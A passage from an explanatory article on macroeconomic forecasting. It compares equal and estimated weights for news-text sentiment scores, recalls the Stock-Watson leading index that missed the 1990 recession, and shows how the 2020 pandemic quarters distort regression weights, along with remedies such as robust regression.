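| Industrial production | 0.006 | 0.987 |
| Employment | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Consumer prices | 0.020 | 0.987 |

The average clearly did better than the lasso, as the forecast combination puzzle would suggest. But the average combines forecasts instead of scores, and the lasso also selected the economic indicators again, so the lasso's poor results may have little to do with how it weighted the text.

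Averaging the six regressions could lower the forecast error even if the text were useless. Each regression selects its own set of economic indicators, and averaging reduces the effect of chance in those selections. The benchmark is a single regression, so it lacks this advantage. The European results suggest this may have happened. For UK GDP at the longer horizons, none of the six scores came close to significance on its own (the smallest p-value was 0.32), yet the average of their forecasts beat the benchmark with a p-value of 0.03. Replacing the six scores with random series and averaging again would show how much of the gain comes from the text.

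Ellingsen and colleagues combined six model forecasts, three based on news and three on economic indicators, using either estimated or equal weights. For consumption, where the news forecasts were clearly better, estimated weights lowered the error by 2 to 12 percent relative to equal weights. For GDP, where the two sources performed about equally well, the errors under the two weightings never differed by more than 2 percent. Theory predicts this pattern, but the study weighted model forecasts, not text-derived scores.

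Putting equal weights on the scores themselves would have required checking their signs first. Barbaglia and colleagues' program treats "interest rate" as a positive term and "increase" as a positive word, so news of a rate rise gets a positive score, although higher rates tend to slow growth. A regression can correct this with a negative weight, but in an equal-weight index the rate rise would count as good news unless the researcher reversed the sign.

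A clean test would change only the weights and keep the economic indicators, standardised scores and forecast dates the same. None of the studies of language-model scores covered here reports such a test.

### The leading index that missed a recession

Weights that worked for past downturns can fail when the next one has a different cause. The classic example of this failure is the index of leading indicators that James Stock and Mark Watson introduced in the late 1980s. It combined seven series, including housing permits, unfilled orders and two interest-rate spreads, to forecast growth over the next six months. A companion index gave the probability of a recession six months ahead. The method was far more rigorous than that of the traditional leading index, and it fitted earlier recessions well.

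The indexes failed to predict the next recession, which began in the summer of 1990. The forecasts were made in real time, so the model could not be adjusted afterwards. Interest-rate spreads had been among the best predictors of earlier recessions, most of which followed a sharp tightening of monetary policy, but they gave little warning in 1990. In a 1993 review, Stock and Watson attributed the failure mainly to the choice of indicators.

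A text index could fail in the same way. Suppose past recessions came with financial trouble, and least squares gives a finance score a weight of 0.6 and an orders score a weight of 0.1. An equal-weight index gives each 0.35. In a recession like the earlier ones, the finance score is 3 standard deviations below its mean and the orders score is 1 below. The estimated weights give the stronger warning, with an index of −1.9 compared with −1.4 for equal weights. In a recession that starts with a collapse in orders, the finance score is at its mean and the orders score is 3 standard deviations below. The estimated weights then give only −0.3, compared with −1.05 for equal weights. More data from before the second recession would not have helped, because the earlier recessions came with financial trouble.

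The meaning of a score can also change. In the UK, the monetary-policy score of Barbaglia and colleagues followed the Bank of England's interest rate until 2008. The Bank then cut the rate to 0.5 percent and left it there for years, and the score became lower and much less variable. A weight estimated before 2008 would then have applied to practically a different series.

The lasso's selection of news topics is especially unstable over time. Ellingsen and colleagues combined the topics with economic indicators and recorded which predictors the lasso selected each quarter. On average, it used only about 5 percent of the news topics, and it dropped them sooner than the indicators. They argue that industrial production always measures the same thing, while a topic's role in the news changes with events. Some of the turnover must also come from the lasso switching between similar series.

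### What two pandemic quarters do to a weight

Most of the replays end before the pandemic or at its very start, so they did not involve estimating weights from 2020 data, as building an index today does. US GDP fell by about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by almost 8 percent in the third, while growth in a normal quarter is around 0.5 percent.

In a hypothetical sample of 70 ordinary quarters, growth has a mean of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 0.6, a score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the slope of growth on the score is 0.20. If two quarters with growth of −8 and 8 percent are added, they account for more than four fifths of the squared variation in growth, so least squares will change the slope considerably to fit them. In this example, the score is 0 in the first quarter of 2020, before the pandemic reached most of the text, −4 in the second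 quarter and −1 in the third.

| Forecast | Slope without 2020 | Slope with 2020 | Growth forecast at a score of −2, without 2020 | With 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Next quarter | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

In the same-quarter regression, terrible news coincides with the collapse, and the slope more than doubles. In the next-quarter regression, the second quarter's terrible news comes just before the rebound, so the slope turns negative. A forecaster who used that negative slope in the next ordinary downturn would predict a boom. The problem is worse with 14 scores, because small differences between the scores in those two quarters let the regression fit both outcomes almost exactly.

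Text itself was probably still useful in 2020. Barbaglia and colleagues report that their European scores helped reveal both the collapse and the rebound, but say the method needs to handle such extremes better. They suggest, among other ideas, letting the weights depend on how many articles discuss a subject on a given day. Ashwin and colleagues found that nonlinear models can help capture extreme movements in growth but need enough data to learn from.

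### Rolling windows and smaller weights for outliers

A rolling window eventually excludes 2020, but until then it makes the distortion in the estimated slope worse. With a 40-quarter window of 38 ordinary quarters and the two extreme ones, the next-quarter slope is −0.42 instead of −0.19. Ten years later the two quarters drop out, and the slope returns to 0.20 although nothing in the economy has changed. Rolling windows also make estimates somewhat less precise in normal times, and when Ellingsen and colleagues tried one, their forecasts became slightly less accurate on average.

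Gradually discounting old data avoids the sudden jump. But if each quarter's weight in the regression halves every ten quarters, the estimates are only about as precise as those from 29 equally weighted quarters, no matter how long the history is. By the earlier break-even rule, 14 scores would then have to explain about half of the variation in growth to forecast as well as the historical mean.

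Forecasters can deal with the pandemic more directly by reducing the influence of outliers. Dropping the two pandemic quarters restores the slope of 0.20. So does weighted least squares, if the forecaster assumes that the errors in those quarters had ten times the usual standard deviation and gives each quarter a weight of one hundredth. With Peter Huber's robust regression (1964), the forecaster doesn't have to identify the unusual quarters, because the method penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. With the usual settings, it would give a slope of about 0.15 instead of 0.20, because it limits the effect of an extreme outcome but not of an extreme score.

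In *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found that, for a standard class of macroeconomic models, dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but not for forecasting, because the model then greatly understates how uncertain the future is. They instead allowed the size of the shocks to rise sharply in those months and estimated by how much.

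A rule that automatically discounts large errors would also discount the last quarter of 2008, unless the index had predicted it. GDP fell by more than 2 percent that quarter, which in the example is over four standard deviations below the mean. Most of the measured benefit of text comes from such quarters, and a regression that largely discounts them estimates its weights mostly from calm periods, when the scores seem much less informative about growth.
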